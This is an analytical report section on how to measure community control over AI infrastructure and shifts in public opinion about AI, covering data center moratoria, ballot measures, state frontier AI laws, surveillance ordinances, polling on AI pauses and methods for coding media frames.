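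Bills and laws are easy to count. Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center* (2026) reports that legislators in more than 30 states filed over 300 bills about data centers in 2026. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) note in *Regulating AI* that state laws related to AI rose from one in 2016 to more than 131 by 2024. These numbers are decent evidence that AI has reached legislators' agendas, the earliest of the four policy stages, but poor evidence that any community has gained power.

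Many bills do not become law. In June, the Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud* (2026) listed the states where legislators had proposed a moratorium. Georgia's and Maryland's bills had not moved past introduction, and Maine's governor had vetoed the one that passed.

A law can also favor the industry. In a tally of data center laws, a tax break for data centers and a ban on them each count as one law. Migineishvili and colleagues studied 18 reports by state AI committees and found that the reports stressed AI's benefits more than its risks, so some of the laws that follow may well promote AI.

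Even a law that restricts data centers may reduce community control. The Georgia bill would have stopped local governments from permitting any data center until December 2028. Residents who opposed data centers would have welcomed the ban, but their town would have lost the power to decide.

### Six questions about a rule

Researchers can compare rules with very different names by *coding* them, which means answering the same questions about each one. Six questions cover most of what matters for community control:

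- *Who decides?* It may be residents, their elected council, a state official or the company itself.
- *Is the decision binding?* If officials may ignore it, it is advice.
- *What does it cover?* A rule may apply to one site, to all large projects, or only to projects that nobody has proposed.
- *How long does it last?*
- *Is it enforced?* This depends on who can go to court, and on whether officials have obeyed the rule so far.
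- *Can a higher government override it?*

| Rule | Who decides | Binding? | What it covers | How long | Enforcement | Override |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium in Edmond, Oklahoma | City council | Yes | New and expanded data centers | To June 30, 2027 | City refuses applications | By the state |
| New York's statewide pause | Governor | Yes | State environmental permits for data centers of 50 MW or more | Up to one year | State agency withholds permits | By Congress or a court; the governor can also end it |
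| Voter approval in Grove City, Ohio | Residents | Yes | Developments above a set size | Until repealed | Too new to judge | By the state |
| Advisory vote in Bloomington, Illinois | Officials, after hearing voters | No | Whether to pause data centers | One vote | None | Not needed |
| Development agreement in St. Louis | City and developer | Yes, as a contract | One project | Term of the contract | Depends on who may sue | Hard once signed |
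| Surveillance ordinance in Oakland, California | City council, advised by a citizen commission | Yes | City surveillance technology | Until amended | Annual reports and lawsuits | By the state |
| Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois | The developer | Only the duty to disclose or undergo audits | The largest AI developers | Until amended | Fines in New York | By Congress |

Adding the answers into a score out of six would be a mistake, because if a decision isn't binding, good answers to all the other questions give residents no power.

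The table also doesn't separate having a power from using it. AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums* explains that American local governments already have considerable authority over what companies build. Edmond's council used a power it already had, whereas Grove City's voters gave themselves a new one. The number of moratoria may therefore rise because councils are refusing more often, even if residents have gained no new right.

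### How many moratoria there are

Published totals of local moratoria in the second half of 2026 range from 54 to 632. S&P Global cites the figure of 54, from a Bipartisan Policy Center report of July 29. In August the investor newsletter Interconnected listed 183 active moratoria, up from 55 in April. Adhikari (2026), in *Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker*, counted 632 jurisdictions on September 10, but Scripps News' *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026) gave a lower figure a month later. Real growth was fast, but it can't explain a total that falls by more than a hundred in a month, so much of the variation must come from how people count.

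Trackers differ in whether they count attempts, rules now in force, or every rule ever adopted. The National League of Cities found 76 local governments that had at least attempted a moratorium or ban, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026). Chang's *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (2026) reports a running total since 2023. The choice of what to count can make a large difference. Of the 222 measures in Bommarito's *Moratorium Nation* (2026), 148 were in force in April, 24 were pending or proposed, and 50 had expired or been replaced or rescinded.

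Counts of moratoria also depend on which kinds of projects they cover. Bommarito includes moratoria on solar farms, wind farms, battery storage and cryptocurrency mining. TradesmenUp compares two counts for North Carolina. A newspaper found 34 local data center moratoria, while a tracker that also covers batteries and crypto-mining logged 40, of which 32 were active.

The remaining differences probably come from how thoroughly each tracker searches. Adhikari's employer, GatherGov, searches the agendas and minutes of more than 9,000 local governments and sells what it finds. The League's list is admittedly incomplete. When it had 76 entries nationwide, researchers at Georgia Tech had found almost 40 moratoria in Georgia alone.

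Even the highest count covers under 2 percent of the about 39,000 counties, cities, towns and townships in the United States. Most of these places have never heard from a developer, so a fairer denominator would be the number of places with an active proposal, but no tracker publishes that figure.

Even a perfect count of local measures against data centers would combine measures that have little in common. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) describes several. Memphis's council split 6–6 on an 18-month moratorium, then passed a 135-day one by 7–5. Boise's moratorium took effect on November 10, when the city had no applications for the large data centers it covers. The council in Jefferson, Texas, passed only a resolution opposing data centers, which doesn't prevent anyone from building one. These differences make it less surprising that SemiAnalysis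 found only three projects that local moratoria were likely to delay.

Most moratoria last 6 to 12 months, and Aton (2026), in *Coming to a county near you*, found that officials mostly intend them as time to write development standards. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) argues that they work only if officials use that time to gather data and make projects more transparent. The rule that replaces a moratorium is therefore a better indicator than the moratorium. In November, the council in Marshalltown, Iowa, debated permanent zoning rules to replace its moratorium for more than three hours and sent part of them back to the planning commission.

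### New York's statewide pause

New York's legislature passed a one-year data center moratorium on June 4, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). But the pause that began on July 14 came from a narrower executive order by Governor Kathy Hochul, who can end it without the legislature's approval. The order covers large data centers that need state environmental permits. It does not apply to permit applications the state had already deemed complete, according to SiliconANGLE's *New York becomes first US state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026), and RCBJ's *Governor Hochul Signs Executive Order Imposing One-Year Moratorium On Large Data Centers* lists exemptions for manufacturing, research, education and health care.

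The order was a substantial victory for opponents, since applications for 39 large data centers were pending in the state. But it is weak evidence of community control, because a town can neither get the state permit for a data center it wants nor extend the pause to keep one out. Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale* reported that Hochul had earlier said municipalities should decide. The Environmental Defense Fund's New York director defended the state's approach with the reasonable argument that town-by-town rules may simply push projects from one place to the next.

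### The ballot measures of 2026

Ballot measures look like the purest form of community control, because residents make the decision themselves. By mid-November American voters had decided 47 local measures about data centers in 2026, and 46 of the results favored limits, according to McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*. Forty of those 46 came on November 3. From the descriptions in Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, they had the following effects:

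| Effect of the vote | Number of results |
|---|---|
| Banned all data centers or most large ones | 17 |
| Gave officials non-binding advice | 9 |
| Refused a particular site or agreement | 6 |
| Paused data centers for six months | 3 |
| Introduced zoning where there had been none | 2 |
| Required voter approval of later projects | 2 |
| Required financial guarantees from developers | 1 |

So 31 of the 40 were binding, and only two gave residents a new say over later projects. Grove City's applies to any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 MW of electricity or 500,000 gallons of water a day. The other, in Janesville, Wisconsin, covers a single site. A similar rule that Port Washington, Wisconsin, passed in April requires a public vote on special tax districts above $10 million, which cities also use for other kinds of development, according to Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the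 ballot this year* (2026). The rule doesn't mention data centers.

The bans may still be worth more to residents than a right to vote on each project, since residents don't have to organize again every time a developer arrives. In Monterey Park, California, voters approved a ban by 86 percent to 14 in June, when at least one project was almost ready to build, according to CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026). How much a ban covers depends on its threshold. Montminy (2026), in *Data Centers on the Ballot*, found that many measures apply only above 25 MW, so a developer could avoid them by splitting a large project into small ones. A measure due for a vote in Mandan, North Dakota, on December 15 would close that gap by counting the combined demand of several data centers.

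The 98 percent success rate is also weaker evidence of what Americans want than it appears. In a September count that Montminy cites, 31 of 38 measures had reached the ballot through citizen petitions, so those 31 came from places where opponents were numerous and organized enough to collect the signatures.

Some opponents of data centers never got a vote. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that residents could not force a referendum on tax incentives for a data center, and the clerk of Marana, Arizona, rejected a petition because it lacked legal descriptions of the land. In Mason, Michigan, the vote never took place because the council repealed the ordinance that petitioners had challenged, though the mayor pointed out that the council could pass it again at its next meeting. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* lists all three among measures that missed the ballot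 or might still reach it, so none of them affects the success rate.

A more basic problem is that the rate measures which side won, but residents exercise the same control whether they vote to allow a data center or ban one. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) sorts every outcome into "Restrict" or "Allow", which is sensible for a results page but not for measuring community control.

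In July, the council in Clarksville, Arkansas, authorized bonds for a data center, and residents collected enough signatures to put the decision to a vote. Platt (2026) reports in *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* that voters upheld the council's decision on December 1, approving up to $55 billion in bonds. Those two measures bring the national record to 46 of 49. An opponent of data centers would call Clarksville a loss, but for community control it is mostly a gain, because residents forced a binding vote. Their power was still limited, because the vote concerned the financing, and construction had already begun.

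The one result on November 3 that favored the industry is harder to classify. Voters in Harwood, North Dakota, voted 325 to 105 against a rule that would have required an independent review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved a large project. Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*, reports that the mayor disputed that this was simply a referendum on data centers. The rule would have strengthened consultation and made the city justify its decisions, but the city would still have made them.

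### Benefits agreements

In a *community benefits agreement*, a developer promises money, jobs or other benefits in exchange for support or approval. St. Louis negotiated about $15 million from the developer of one proposed data center, including money for transportation and environmental justice programs. The developer also accepted targets for hiring, wages and transparency. Route Fifty reported that the National League of Cities found only four cities with comprehensive development agreements of this kind.

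Such an agreement sets terms, so it can be a form of community control, but the amount of money is a poor guide to whether it is. Residents may have been glad to accept $15 million for a project their city could have refused, or the same sum may be compensation for having no choice because the project was going ahead anyway. A researcher would need to know whether the city had the power to refuse the project, whether residents took part in the negotiations, and whether anyone besides the city can sue if the developer breaks its promises.

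### Surveillance ordinances and compliance

Cities have a longer record of controlling police technology than of controlling data centers. By 2021, 25 American jurisdictions had passed some version of a model law called Community Control Over Police Surveillance. These ordinances generally require a public process and a vote by elected officials before police can acquire a new surveillance tool.

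Oakland's surveillance ordinance is among the strongest. The city council may approve a surveillance technology only after considering the advice of a citizen Privacy Advisory Commission and finding that the benefits outweigh the costs. The police must also report every year on the technologies they use. These duties did not guarantee compliance. In a 2021 lawsuit, the group Secure Justice alleged that the police and the city attorney had withheld documents the commission had asked for. The commission's nine members were volunteers without full-time staff, so they had little capacity to pursue missing records.

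Detroit's 2021 ordinance has a wider gap. It requires a public hearing and a council vote before police use new surveillance technology, but it lets them skip council approval in "exigent circumstances". Tawana Petty, who had campaigned for years against facial recognition in the city, objected that the police would define those circumstances themselves. A count of surveillance ordinances would not show this difference between Oakland and Detroit.

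Cities have also weakened such rules after passing them. New Orleans banned police use of facial recognition in 2020 and allowed it again for some investigations in 2022. In 2024 San Francisco's voters passed Proposition E, which lets police use a new surveillance tool for up to a year before they submit a policy for approval. The measure reduced oversight, as critics said, but voters chose it themselves, so in this case community control led to looser limits on police technology.

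### The legibility trap

Pandey and Saxena argue that participation can fail even when officials run it sincerely. Agencies can account only for what they have recorded, and they choose the categories for recording it before anyone speaks. Those categories cover questions about data security but usually leave out demands that the agency not use the system at all. The agency can then truthfully report that it consulted people, even though their strongest objection could not have affected the decision. Pandey and Saxena call this the *legibility trap*, borrowing from the political scientist James Scott, who described how states simplify society to administer it.

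They tested the idea on 22 documents about Allegheny County's family-scoring software, facial recognition in Detroit and the Oakland ordinance. For each document, they noted how it quoted residents, which words it used to describe their comments and the decision, and where their views appeared. They also compared it with what residents had said elsewhere to find what it left out.

Allegheny County's documents emphasize six meetings about the software. According to the county's evaluation, the people consulted were agency staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. In separate research, affected families had objected to treating poverty as a sign that parents are dangerous, but the official documents don't show that the county considered this objection.

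In Detroit, the objection did get on the record. At a council meeting in September 2020, Petty said the city was using racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. The council extended the contract, and Councilmember James Tate explained his vote by citing crime victims who wanted police to have every possible tool. Pandey and Saxena conclude that the council turned a claim about racial injustice into one preference among several, which the others could outweigh.

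They think Oakland partly escaped the trap because it met four conditions. The law established a binding power to refuse before any particular proposal came up, the oversight body was independent of the police, the city had to justify each technology, and the police had to report every year. These conditions overlap with most of the six questions in the coding scheme, but the scheme doesn't cover the burden of proof. This matters because a community has more power when the agency must prove benefit than when the community must prove harm.

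Pandey and Saxena answer the objection that three American cases can't support such a general theory by saying they chose the cases for contrast, not as a representative sample. They also say a well-designed participatory process would refute the theory if, without outside legal authority, it produced real accountability over a public AI system already in use. They found no such process in the literature they reviewed.

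A better reply is that documents show only what officials wrote down, not everything that influenced them. Tate seems to have understood the objection and disagreed with it, and losing a vote is different from having one's view filtered out. The theory is also hard to refute if even Oakland's success counts as the trap moving from ignoring people to disobeying the law.

The zoning vote in Peculiar, Missouri, supports part of this reply. Residents could speak but had no veto, and the aldermen still voted unanimously for what the residents wanted. Peculiar doesn't meet Pandey and Saxena's test, because the dispute was about a building rather than a public AI system. But it suggests that elections can partly substitute for a legal veto. Aldermen need votes from the people who fill the meeting room, and residents of other towns have started recall elections over data centers.

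Families under investigation by a child welfare agency have much less electoral power. They are few, often poor, and may be afraid to speak in public. The legibility trap argument is most convincing when applied to groups like these, and they have the most to gain from a binding right to refuse.

The paper is a strong reason to distrust counts of meetings, attendees and comments as indicators, since these are the agency's outputs. A better indicator would be how often a process has ended in a refusal or a changed plan. It would still miss deterrence, since police may not propose a tool that they expect a commission to reject.

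### State laws on frontier AI

The three main state laws on frontier AI give communities no power to refuse anything. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report an incident (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois passed the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

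Under all three laws, the developer still decides what to build. An audit may show that a company broke its own safety rules, but residents can't use that finding to veto a model. The penalties are also small. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, at most 0.2 percent of a covered company's annual revenue.

The laws improve disclosure and state oversight, which may still help movements indirectly. Incident reports and audits could supply evidence for stricter laws later, and whistleblowers could reveal things campaigners would not otherwise learn. The federal government currently holds the power to stop a frontier model. In June it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, and no community took part in that decision.

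### Preemption

*Preemption* is a higher government's power to override or forbid the rules of a lower one. American cities and counties get their powers from the states, and in most states the legislature can take many of those powers back. Pandey and Saxena note that some jurisdictions have responded to resistance by trying to preempt local review of AI infrastructure altogether. A state moratorium on data centers also preempts local decisions when it prevents a town that wants a data center from approving one.

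The most ambitious federal attempt to limit state AI regulation was a proposed ten-year moratorium, which would have put federal funding at risk for states that passed restrictive rules. Congress rejected it in 2025, as Migineishvili and colleagues recount. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't strike down a state law on its own.

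In late 2026, states were still acting as if their laws would survive. New York, for example, had opened registration by November for the developers its law covers. At a White House event that summer, Trump urged mayors and governors to accept data centers, which suggests that the decision was still theirs.

The threat of preemption makes every state and local rule less secure, so a careful researcher would record whether a higher government can override a rule and whether anyone is trying to. An attempt may also be a sign that the rule matters, because companies have little reason to fight a rule that costs them nothing. But the sign is ambiguous, since a company may object more to the cost of following fifty different laws than to any one state's requirements.

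## Changing narratives: attention, opinion and framing

Many campaigners also want to change how people think about AI, even if no law or building changes as a result. They often call this changing the narrative, a phrase that can mean at least five different things. In September 2026, after warnings about rogue AI agents, public alarm about AI rose sharply and people paid much more attention to it, but their overall opinion of it hardly changed. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, 53 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55 percent in March.

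### Five meanings of narrative change

| What may change | Usual indicator | How researchers collect it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Salience*: how much attention AI gets, and how highly people rank it among other issues | Share of people who name AI as a top problem; share of news or searches about it | Open survey questions, news archives, search data | Attention can rise without anyone changing their mind |
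| *Opinion*: what people think of AI or of a policy | Share who are worried, or who support a pause | Polls | The wording and the choice of answers can move the result |
| *Media frame*: the account of AI that says what the problem is, who caused it and what should be done | Share of articles that use the frame | People or language models label a sample of articles | Journalists may quote a frame they don't share |
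| *Targets' language*: the words officials and companies use | Number of speeches or statements that use a movement's terms | Parliamentary records, company statements | Speakers can adopt the words without the policy |
| *Unquestioned assumptions*, such as that AI's advance is inevitable | Share who expect ever stronger AI to arrive | Surveys, or close reading of what texts take for granted | Expecting something differs from thinking nobody can prevent it |

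Salience looks like the easiest of the five to measure, but polls and search data both capture it imperfectly. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name, in their own words, the country's most important problem. Someone who fears losing a job to AI may answer "jobs", and Gallup would have no reason to count that as a mention of AI. Many people who search for AI do so because they want to use it, not because they are worried about it.

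### What the polls on AI show

The Pew Research Center has the most useful long-running survey series. It asks people whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited (Pew Research Center, 2026). The latest survey, in June 2026, had 3,488 respondents.

| Date | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
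|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) reports that concerned Americans outnumbered excited ones by about two to one in 2021 and by more than five to one in 2026. Nearly all of the change came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, when millions of people first tried ChatGPT and the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter. Pew reworded the question after 2021, but the jump came later, so the rewording can't explain it. Since that summer, the share who are mainly concerned has barely changed, while PauseAI and most of the other new groups have grown.

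That doesn't prove the groups had no effect, since concern might have faded without them. The question also can't detect changes in strength of feeling, because a person who goes from mild unease to real fear gives the same answer both times. An Ipsos survey of 2,545 adults in October 2026, which Roser also covers, did measure this. Seventeen percent called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2 percent "extremely good".

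Another good series shows a different trend, with Gallup (2026) reporting that attitudes improved for two years and then cooled in 2026, especially among young adults. A campaign that had not named a series in advance could pick whichever one suits it.

Comparing polls by different organizations is riskier still. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent of the 2,140 adults AP-NORC polled on September 24–28 said AI was developing too quickly, 8 percent said too slowly, and about a quarter said the pace was right. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) puts the share who said too quickly at 63 percent in February. These similar figures don't show whether opinion changed in the seven months between the polls, because Pew let people say they were not sure, and 16 percent did, while nearly everyone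 in the AP-NORC poll chose one of the three speeds. Among Pew's respondents who had a view, 75 percent said too quickly.

Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports a higher figure, 71 percent, from an Economist/YouGov poll in May. YouGov (2026) draws its respondents from an opt-in panel of people who sign up to take surveys, whereas Pew and AP-NORC recruit theirs at random. Roser leaves out opt-in polls, citing one in which 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the question to its own panel, only 3 percent did. Opt-in polls aren't always that far off, but their margins of error don't cover this kind of mistake.

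### Polls on local data centers

Opinion on data centers has moved much more than opinion on AI. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) reports on two surveys of Americans, one in February and March 2026 and the other in June and July. Opposition to new data centers in people's own areas rose from 49 to 61 percent. The share who expected AI to affect the country badly over the next ten years went from 42 to 39 percent, which is within the margin of error. Of the 1,320 people in the second survey, 1,241 had also answered the first, so the rise in opposition mostly reflects people changing their minds rather than a change in who was surveyed.

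*Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) reports a shift in the same direction in a much larger Pew survey of 10,548 adults, conducted between July 20 and August 9. Fifty-four percent thought data centers were mostly bad for the environment, up from 39 percent in January, and 49 percent thought they were mostly bad for the quality of life nearby, up from 30 percent. These views may not be settled, since many respondents said they were unsure. CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026) also found that few people said they knew a lot about data centers.

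The level of opposition depends heavily on the question. On March 2–18, during Annenberg's first survey, Gallup (2026) asked 1,000 adults by telephone whether they favored or opposed "the construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence." Seventy-one percent were opposed, 22 points more than Annenberg found. Gallup offered four answers, from strongly favor to strongly oppose, while Annenberg also let people say they neither supported nor opposed it. A quarter of Annenberg's respondents chose that answer in the summer. The neutral option probably explains most of the gap, although Annenberg's use of mainly online surveys may also contribute.

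Other polls fall in between or higher. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* asked more than 3,200 adults nearly the same question as Gallup, and 65 percent were opposed. TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026) reports 69 percent from Decision Desk and 75 percent from Heatmap Pro, which polled 2,045 registered voters in mid-August. Comparing Annenberg's 49 percent with Heatmap Pro's 75 percent would suggest a rise of 26 points, more than twice the rise Annenberg measured by asking the same question twice.

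Opposition to data centers is also weak evidence that people have turned against AI. In April, Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) tested two descriptions of a data center, only one of which mentioned AI. Opposition to building data centers nationally was 55 percent when the description mentioned AI and 51 percent when it didn't. Annenberg found that heavy users of AI were much more hopeful about the technology than people who never use it, but almost as likely to oppose a data center nearby (60 percent compared with 64 percent). Many people apparently object to having the building nearby, as they would to other large facilities. In the same Gallup survey, 53 percent opposed a nuclear plant in their area.

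### Two questions about a pause

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, a research and polling group, asked 1,007 likely voters two questions about the same policy, a temporary legal ban on building AI systems "more powerful than those currently in existence" until research proved such systems safe. The institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording and results.

The first question offered a choice between this temporary ban and no regulation of AI systems, with users responsible for anything illegal they did. The ban won by 63 percent to 17. The second question replaced the no-regulation option with "regulatory guardrails", which would require safety measures and security standards for the most advanced models. The ban lost by 66 percent to 21.

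Support for what is in effect a pause therefore fell by 42 points within one survey, even though both questions described the ban almost identically. Neither result is wrong, since most voters seem to prefer guardrails to a ban, and a ban to nothing. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) sensibly interprets the 63 percent more as a rejection of unregulated AI than as a call for prohibition. The respondents came from opt-in panels, so both levels of support could be off, but the gap between them is more reliable because the same people answered both questions.

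Other pollsters' results cover a similar range. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* opens its question with "Some experts have proposed a temporary pause", which lends the idea authority. The question mentions no alternative policy. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 47 percent chose slowing down.

| What people could choose | Share for stopping |
|---|---|
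| Support or oppose a temporary pause until stronger regulations are in place (Verasight, 1,509 adults, July 30–August 4, 2025) | 67% |
| A temporary ban or no regulation (AI Policy Institute, 1,007 likely voters, June 10–11, 2026) | 63% |
| Stop until safety can be evaluated, slow down, or one of two other options (Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026) | 30% |
| A temporary ban or guardrails (AI Policy Institute, the same voters) | 21% |

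Support for a pause among Americans is two-thirds in some polls and only a fifth in others, so campaigners and lobbyists can each truthfully cite a figure that suits them. To learn what people would choose in practice, pollsters should offer the policies that legislators are considering. In the autumn of 2026 those included safety standards, so the lower figures are probably the better guide. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly concluded in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

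Mentioning a downside of regulation also affects poll answers. In Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), a majority preferred stricter rules even if America might lose its lead. But Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026) describes a Politico poll in which people were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind. "Stricter rules" may simply sound like a smaller sacrifice than "slow down".

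### Agreeing, ranking and voting

Eighty-six percent of the AI Policy Institute's respondents agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch". They agreed without having to give anything up, and without being told who would hold the switch or what it would do to the economy. The result shows that few people object to the idea, but not that anyone would accept a trade-off to get it.

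AP-NORC came closer to measuring priorities by asking how important various goals should be to the government. About eight in ten adults called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important. About as many said the same about protecting workers, as did most about limiting environmental harm and growing the economy. Because a person can rate every goal as extremely important, these ratings don't show which goals people would put first. To find that out, a pollster has to make respondents rank the goals, divide a fixed budget among the goals, or choose between hypothetical candidates who disagree on several issues.

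The AI Policy Institute also found that 74 percent expect AI to become a more important political issue. A person can make that prediction without planning to vote differently.

Even voters who rank AI first may have no way to express that in an election if the parties look alike on the issue. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. The local ballot measures are therefore unusually good evidence, because residents voted on data centers directly and most of the votes were binding. There is no comparable record for a pause on frontier AI.

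### How researchers count frames

Polls measure what the public thinks. To find out whether journalists describe AI differently from before, researchers count frames, in four steps.

Researchers start by choosing a *corpus*, the set of texts they will study. A search for "superintelligence" will mostly find articles about extreme risks. A search for "artificial intelligence" will also find product reviews, and may miss a local story about a "server farm". Researchers also have to decide how to count repeated stories. For example, the Associated Press's account of its October poll also ran on Netscape's news portal. A study of what readers see should count both copies, but a study of what journalists choose to write should count one.

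The next step is to write a *codebook*, a set of instructions that turns each frame into questions two people can answer in the same way. That poll story, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), shows why this is hard. It describes AI escaping human control as a growing concern, gives President Trump's argument that slowing down would help China, and quotes a truck driver who fears for his job. One article thus contains frames about losing control, a race and work. The codebook must specify whether coders record all three or only the main one, and whether a frame counts when a journalist merely quotes someone who uses it.

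Two coders then label the same articles separately, and the researchers check how often they agree. When a frame is rare, the simple percentage of agreement can make the coding look more reliable than it is. Suppose each coder finds an "AI is inevitable" frame in 10 of 100 articles, but only four articles are on both lists. The coders agree on those four and on the 84 that neither picked, so their agreement is 88 percent. By chance alone they would agree on 82 percent (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the possible improvement over chance they achieved, here (0.88 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.33. Researchers often want about 0.8, so this pair needs a clearer codebook.

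The last step is to label the whole corpus, and language models have made that cheap. *ChatGPT outperforms crowd workers for text-annotation tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) tested ChatGPT on 6,183 tweets and news articles. ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate on average than people hired online, at less than a third of a cent per label, and models have improved greatly since.

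Labeling articles with a model can still give a wrong trend if the errors are mostly in one direction. Suppose 10 percent of articles use a frame, and a model correctly flags 80 percent of those but also wrongly flags 10 percent of the others. The measured share will be 17 percent. If the true share doubles to 20 percent, the measured share will be 24 percent, so the doubling will look like a much smaller rise. Labeling more articles with the same model doesn't correct this error.

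In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labeling tasks from published social science with 18 models. Even with the best of those models, the labels led to a wrong conclusion on about one hypothesis in three. Researchers usually guard against this by having people also label a random sample from each period, then using those labels to estimate the model's errors and correct the totals. They should also use the same version of the model throughout, because a new version can make coverage appear to change when it hasn't.

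*Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (Xian, Li and colleagues, 2024) used automated methods to analyse 24,827 articles from January 2018 to November 2023. Their tone was mostly neutral to positive, but more positive in business stories than in stories about regulation and security. Coverage surged around major AI developments and policy debates, so a campaign that reports its press mentions as an achievement may be counting coverage that those events produced.

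An article's tone can differ from its frame, since even a gloomy article can treat ever stronger AI as inevitable. *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) is older but gives a more useful baseline. It examined 760 British articles and found that nearly 60 percent were about industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the people and organizations quoted came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Repeating that count today would show whether movements are now quoted more often.

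### Whether extinction warnings crowd out present harms

People who campaign against biased or unsafe AI systems already in use have often worried that talk of extinction distracts from their cause. If they are right, a movement that succeeds in shifting the narrative towards extinction would set back their campaigns.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe make people less concerned about the harms AI causes now. In three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they randomly assigned participants to read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its immediate harms, or about its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias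 and misinformation. Throughout, participants were more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

Random assignment makes this strong evidence about readers. The Quinnipiac poll is also consistent with it. In that poll, 73 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but when asked to choose, 52 percent were more concerned about people using AI to do harm and 33 percent about AI agents acting on their own.

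The experiments can't settle the whole dispute, because newspaper space and legislators' time are much closer to fixed than worry is. A parliament that spends an afternoon on superintelligence can't spend it on a faulty benefits algorithm, though a reader can worry about both. Testing for crowding out in the press and in parliament would mean comparing how much coverage and debate each subject gets before and after a surge of extinction warnings. Total coverage and debate may also grow, so present harms could get a smaller share but more attention than before.

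### The belief that AI is inevitable

PauseAI's leaders want to break the belief that nobody can stop the race to build stronger AI. In a survey from the Future of Life Institute (2025), a majority of Americans believed that superhuman AI would be developed, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. Given these shares, more than a tenth of adults must hold both views, and probably many more do.

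This could mean that campaigners have convinced people that AI development should be paused, but not that a pause is possible. But some people may expect superhuman AI because they think governments could stop it but won't. They blame politicians and might join a campaign, while people who think nobody could stop it probably won't join. Pollsters could separate the two groups by asking whether governments could prevent superhuman AI if they tried. It would also help if a neutral pollster asked, because the institute campaigns for a ban.

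Surveys are an awkward way to measure assumptions, because asking people about an assumption prompts them to question it. What writers take for granted may reveal more. A researcher could count how often writers discuss what will happen "when" AI surpasses people, and how often they use "if" instead.

### When officials and companies use a movement's words

Ortutay and Sanders reported in October that even leaders of companies building frontier AI were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. Movements tend to treat such statements as victories. The leaders may have been persuaded, or they may have adopted popular language without supporting the policy it calls for.

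A movement's targets may also have used its language before it did. Sam Altman wrote in 2015, eight years before PauseAI started, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. When he and Greg Brockman proposed limits on AI in November 2026, they may have been returning to an old concern. Before claiming that a target has adopted its language, a movement should check who used it first.

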